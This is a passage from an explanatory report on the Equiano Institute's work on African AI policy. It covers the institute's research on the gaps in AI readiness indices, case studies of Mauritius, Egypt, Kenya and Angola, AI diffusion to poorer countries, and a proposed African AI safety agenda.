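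Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $294,000 for Equiano's adviser Cecil Abungu to organise a research fellowship, which was closer to what Makiievskyi had in mind. The fellowship was for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa, and it covered effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. The grant was 120 times what Equiano raised on Manifund, which suggests that funders were willing to pay for African talent when the proposal was a fellowship with a narrower purpose.

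Besides scholarships, though, the Cape Town fellowship depended on a university, an office, research managers and an organisation that already knew the local students. One of the managers, Claude Formanek, had been on Equiano's founding team. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* also includes him among its doctoral students, and in it he writes that he wants to develop AI expertise in South Africa. Makiievskyi's advice looks right about paying people, but somebody still had to build most of what a lab provides.

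Paid places also don't help the roughly 990 applicants who didn't get one. Some were already strong researchers, but others presumably needed a first project and someone to read their drafts, which a volunteer lab can offer cheaply. AI Safety South Africa has done something similar on a larger scale, running two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Equiano's free fellowship may have met the same need, and the easiest way to find out would be a list of its fellows and what they did next.

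## What has the institute contributed to African AI policy?

Kgomo's account of training UN diplomats is hard to check, but some of the institute's policy research is public. The most substantial piece is *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, in which Diallo and colleagues argue that international rankings fail to capture how ready African countries are for AI. It came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2025, after review for the Data for Policy conference. It is presumably the Data for Policy paper that Kgomo mentioned on Manifund without naming it.

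The paper is only partly Equiano's work. Kadijatou Diallo of Harvard and Jonathan Smith of Meta designed the study, retrieved and analysed the data, and wrote the first draft. Kgomo and the two other Equiano members worked on the country case studies with Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Kgomo was also the corresponding author, the contact for the journal and readers. The criticism of the rankings is therefore probably mostly Diallo and Smith's.

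### Gaps in the rankings

Diallo and colleagues collected seven frameworks for assessing AI readiness or AI policy, two of them meant for companies and one for Indian cities, and broke each into its indicators. They counted how many of the African Union's 55 members appeared in the published results. A country counted as covered if it had a value on at least one indicator.

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2022*, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, had the widest coverage and included 52 of the 55. Stanford University's AI Index included 16. An index from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, included one, though it rates companies rather than governments. There were also mistakes. Stanford's 2021 report credited only Kenya and Tunisia with announcing AI strategies, when Mauritius and Egypt had already published theirs. Stanford had corrected this by 2023.

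A country's score in an index can rest on little data. Oxford Insights measured the quality of engineering education with the QS university rankings, where Diallo and colleagues found African universities from only South Africa and Egypt. It measured open data (public data that anyone may reuse) with the Global Data Barometer, which covers only 23 African states. According to Diallo and colleagues, the other African states received a 0 on that indicator instead of "not available".

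The treatment of missing data could change a country's average a lot. For example, a country that scores 60 and 50 on two indicators and has no data for a third averages 36.7 if the missing score counts as 0, and 55 if it is left out.

However, Oxford Insights writes in its methods annex that, for most indicators with gaps, it filled in the average for countries in the same region and income group. It doesn't list the exceptions, so open data may have been one of them, or Diallo and colleagues may have misread the data. If the invented country's peers averaged 30 on the missing indicator, its score would be 46.7. This method lowers the score less than a zero would, but it still puts a country that is ahead of its neighbours closer to their level.

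The open data indicator also makes up only 1/45 of the total score. It is one of five indicators in its group, the group is one of three in its pillar, and the pillar is one of three, with equal weights at each level. Raising the indicator from 0 to 100 would add 2.2 points to the total, which would have moved Angola from 163rd to 158th.

The yes-or-no indicator for whether a country has a national AI strategy was a better target for criticism. It is the only indicator in one of the government pillar's four groups, so it is worth 1/12 of the total score, or 8.3 points. Kenya did not adopt a strategy until 2025. If it scored zero on this indicator in 2022, full marks would have raised it from 90th to 66th. Kenya had set up an AI taskforce in 2018 and had a ten-year digital plan, but this kind of indicator gives little or no credit for such work. Diallo and colleagues make the general complaint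 but don't do this calculation, which would have strengthened their case.

### Four countries

The case studies cover Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. For each country, Diallo and colleagues compared laws, plans and official announcements with its 2022 scores from Oxford Insights, and looked for one area where improvement would help most.

| Country | Total score | World rank (of 181) | Government | Technology sector | Data and infrastructure |
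|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 53.38 | 57 | 68.65 | 31.16 | 60.34 |
| Egypt | 49.42 | 65 | 63.46 | 36.07 | 48.72 |
| Kenya | 40.36 | 90 | 40.36 | 28.76 | 51.95 |
| Angola | 24.77 | 163 | 21.33 | 14.98 | 37.99 |

Mauritius came first in Africa, but Diallo and colleagues think its data score hides a weak data protection law. They say the law neglects private firms, gives people no right to move their data from one service to another, and has no clear process for keeping it up to date. They also report concerns about the government's access to CCTV footage and its compulsory re-registration of mobile users.

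Parts of this case are confusing. Diallo and colleagues describe the law as applying to "entities based in Mauritius", which would normally include companies. They write in one place that the data score fails to capture the weakness and in another that it reveals a need for improvement. Oxford Insights counts data protection law under the government pillar, so the data score doesn't measure it. Their underlying point is still a good one, because a country can have a law without enforcing it.

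The complaint about Egypt is that its technology score misses recent efforts to attract investment. The government had budgeted $318 million for digital transformation, allowed companies to register without physical premises and cut the minimum capital for one-person firms. Egypt also produced more AI research papers than any other African country. But its technology score was already the third highest in Africa, after South Africa's and Tunisia's. Reforms made in 2022 could hardly have produced many new companies by the time of that year's index, so a low score for results could simply mean that good policies hadn't worked yet.

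Kenya is the most convincing case. Its government score was 28 points below that of Mauritius, although it had the taskforce and the digital plan, which aimed to use AI in farming and health care. President William Ruto also told the technology ministry to draft AI legislation, but he did so in September 2023, too late for the 2022 index. Only the taskforce and the plan can therefore be used to question the score.

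In Angola, the case study's findings matched the index. Oil dominates the economy, 44% of citizens lacked clean water, and university staff had gone on strike three times in two years. Diallo and colleagues write that AI is understandably not the government's main concern. They recommend putting local AI experts on official taskforces, investing in electricity and data infrastructure, and teaching more science and technology in schools.

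In the view of Diallo and colleagues, the index rated Mauritius too high, Egypt and Kenya too low, and Angola about right. This suggests that the index has a good deal of error, but not clearly a bias against Africa. Four hand-picked countries, three of them among the continent's top six, could not settle whether such a bias exists. The judgements are qualitative, and Diallo and colleagues did not recalculate any scores, so readers cannot tell how far a better method would move each country. The paper is strongest on which countries and data are missing and weaker on how much these gaps change the rankings.

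### What should an index measure instead?

Diallo and colleagues propose five indicators for future assessments:

- foundational technology infrastructure, which covers policies on data protection, digital government, communications technology and technical skills;
- the speed at which a country adopts new technology, as well as its current level;
- the environment for AI legislation, including draft laws and agencies or working groups dedicated to AI;
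- economic and development context, such as income levels and sources of funding other than venture capital;
- geopolitical context, including whether neighbours and trade partners are well prepared.

The legislation indicator is probably the most useful, because it would count the kind of work Kenya had done. Africa's rapid adoption of mobile banking is a good reason to measure speed, but speed is trickier because a country can triple its number of AI start-ups just by going from two to six.

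Diallo and colleagues want assessors to take low incomes into account, which makes sense for judging how well a government is doing with what it has. But a poor country with an excellent government may still be unready for AI, and adjusting its score for poverty would hide this. Separate scores for effort and readiness might work better.

Their three recommendations to African governments are more conventional: better public data with clearer rules for its use and protection, more cooperation between countries, and public consultation on AI strategies together with training for workers. They suggest that universities and civil society groups could help collect and maintain the data, which would support governments that can't afford to do it alone.

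### What has changed since 2022?

The index grew from 181 countries to 193 in Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) and to 195 in the 2025 edition by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026). Equatorial Guinea, one of the three African Union members missing in 2022, is now ranked 187th. The number of indicators has grown from 39 to 69, and the index now measures how well a government can harness AI for the public's benefit, where it used to cover only public services. Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the new approach, none of which is missing African data, so there is no sign that the paper led to it.

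Egypt has risen to 52nd and Kenya to 68th, while Mauritius has fallen to 67th. Diallo and colleagues would have expected moves in these directions. But Angola, whose low rank they accepted, has also climbed 22 places, as many as Kenya, to reach 141st. Because the ranking now uses a new method and covers more countries, these changes are not good evidence of real progress or decline. Oxford Insights published the new edition in December 2025 and replaced it a month later because some scores were wrong.

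Iida and colleagues also think China's rank probably understates its abilities, because outsiders have so little information about them. Part of what Diallo and colleagues found in Africa may therefore be a general problem with scoring countries from outside.

African governments have meanwhile published many more strategies. Iida and colleagues count 29 sub-Saharan countries with one in place or under development. The OECD case study *AI governance in Africa* (2026) lists about 17 African countries that had adopted a strategy by April 2026, including Nigeria, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, which did so in 2025. The exact number is uncertain because the list shows Lesotho's strategy as both finished and still being drafted, and gives two different years for Zimbabwe's.

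Tech Labari has now also published an index closer to what Diallo and colleagues wanted. Its *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) scores African countries on twelve criteria, including how specific a strategy is and which institution is responsible for it. Tech Labari praises Zambia for early progress with a smaller economy, and finds that countries still drafting a strategy often depend on donors or universities to keep the work going.

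Carrying out the strategies is now the harder task. Officials from 12 African countries discussed it at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. The OECD reports shortages of computing power, stable funding, good data and regulators who can assess AI risks. Its advice includes enforcing existing data protection laws before writing new AI laws, and sharing infrastructure across borders, which is close to what Diallo and colleagues had recommended.

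### How does AI spread to poorer countries?

In February 2025 the institute also published "AI Diffusion Strategy Under Strain?" by Rafael Andersson Lipcsey, Kgomo and Joanna Wiaterek, according to Wiaterek's list of publications. Andersson Lipcsey was the sole author of an earlier, longer paper on AI diffusion, so its findings should not be credited to Kgomo or the institute.

*AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) describes three channels through which AI reaches an economy. The slowest is global value chains, in which companies in several countries each do part of the work on a product and pick up technology from one another. Joint research is faster, though universities' ideas take time to reach businesses. The fastest is direct exchange of knowledge between companies.

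Andersson Lipcsey chose measurable stand-ins for each channel. Those for value chains were the share of foreign value in a country's exports and the share of its own value in other countries' exports. Co-written AI papers stood in for research, and AI questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, stood in for exchanges between companies. The study compared 16 lower-middle-income countries, including Egypt, Nigeria, Senegal and Tunisia, with Britain, France, Hungary and Sweden.

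The United States mattered more than China in knowledge, though China mattered more in trade. On average, Americans answered 17.3% of the poorer countries' AI questions, while people in China answered 0.97%. For Nigeria, the American share was 27.7%. The gap was smaller in research, where the United States was involved in about 7% of papers and China in 5.5%. Andersson Lipcsey suggests that countries wanting AI quickly may gain more from research ties with the United States than from trade with China.

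Tunisia led the poorer group in research but had only about a fifth as many AI publications per person as Sweden. Andersson Lipcsey concludes that the gap is narrowing, because publications per person rose by an average of 60.1% in the poorer countries and 25.4% in the richer ones between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023. Faster percentage growth narrows the relative gap but can still widen the absolute one. If a poorer country goes from 20 papers to 32 and a richer one from 100 to 125, the difference between them grows from 80 papers to 93.

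The Stack Overflow figures are the weakest part. Myanmar's questions rose from 8 in 2018 to 32 in 2020, a fourfold increase but only 24 more questions. Many programmers now ask a chatbot instead, which is partly why Andersson Lipcsey left out 2022 and 2023. The sample also included no low-income countries, which excludes much of Africa.

The policy question is how fast AI should spread. A country's companies may lose business to foreign competitors if it spreads slowly, but people may lose jobs before the government can pay for retraining if it spreads quickly. Andersson Lipcsey recommends sharing the economic gains and making bilateral agreements alongside global ones, but does not identify an ideal speed.

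For now, slow adoption looks like the more immediate concern in Africa. TechCabal Insights' *The building blocks Africa needs for AI adoption* (2025) reports Microsoft's finding that no African country had reached 20% adoption. It names electricity, data centres, internet access, skills and language as the obstacles.

### An African agenda for AI safety

The institute's most direct link to safety policy is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (August 2025), which Wiaterek co-wrote with Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and others. Kgomo was not a co-author. The paper found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Kenya was the only African member of the international network of such institutes.

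They also looked at how much African countries were doing about AI safety, accuracy and reliability. The Global Center on AI Governance, where several of them work, had found evidence of activity in 11 of 41 countries for its Global Index on Responsible AI. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories: government frameworks, government actions and work by others. Even there, one of the main documents was a digital plan that said a future AI strategy should make systems safe.

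The count has a weakness that Diallo and colleagues had noticed in other indices, which is that finding no evidence doesn't prove a country has done nothing. The researchers also stopped collecting data in November 2023, too early to include South Africa's draft AI policy framework of 2024. Still, the general picture seems right. Iida and colleagues found that 13 sub-Saharan countries promised in their strategies to monitor AI risks, but only four had a detailed method for assessing them.

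*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has a five-point plan:

- base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to economic harm;
- set up an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models and study risks in the region;
- teach the public about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers;
- build a multilingual early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation;
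- hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a first mandate of at least ten years.

The forum has the best political foundation, because the African Union had already called for a yearly conference on AI safety and security in its 2024 strategy. The safety institute would be harder to set up. Segun and colleagues want it to evaluate the most advanced models, but Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The institute would need computing power from abroad, perhaps from the same companies whose models it was testing. The plan includes no budget or source of funding.

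Wiaterek and colleagues, including Equiano's former adviser Cecil Abungu, had addressed related recommendations to the Africa AI Council in a paper in May 2025. Besides trained experts, they want the region to have evidence on local effects and ways to test models, including red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Brookings published the paper, so it is better evidence of the influence of people close to Equiano than of the institute's own influence.

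Part of the agenda has since gone ahead. On 28 September 2025 the University of Cape Town opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security together with the Global Center on AI Governance, as Julius reported in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British Foreign Office support the hub, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The hub's purposes include getting African priorities into global safety debates and strengthening democratic resilience, as the Canadian funder explains in *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025).

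The hub resembles the proposed safety institute, but it is a university laboratory rather than an African Union body with a mandate from governments. It opened about a month after the agenda appeared, so its founders must have been planning it already. Equiano's connection is indirect. Wiaterek wrote the agenda with people from both of the hub's founding organisations, including Jonathan Shock, a Cape Town academic who spoke about the hub's purpose when it launched.
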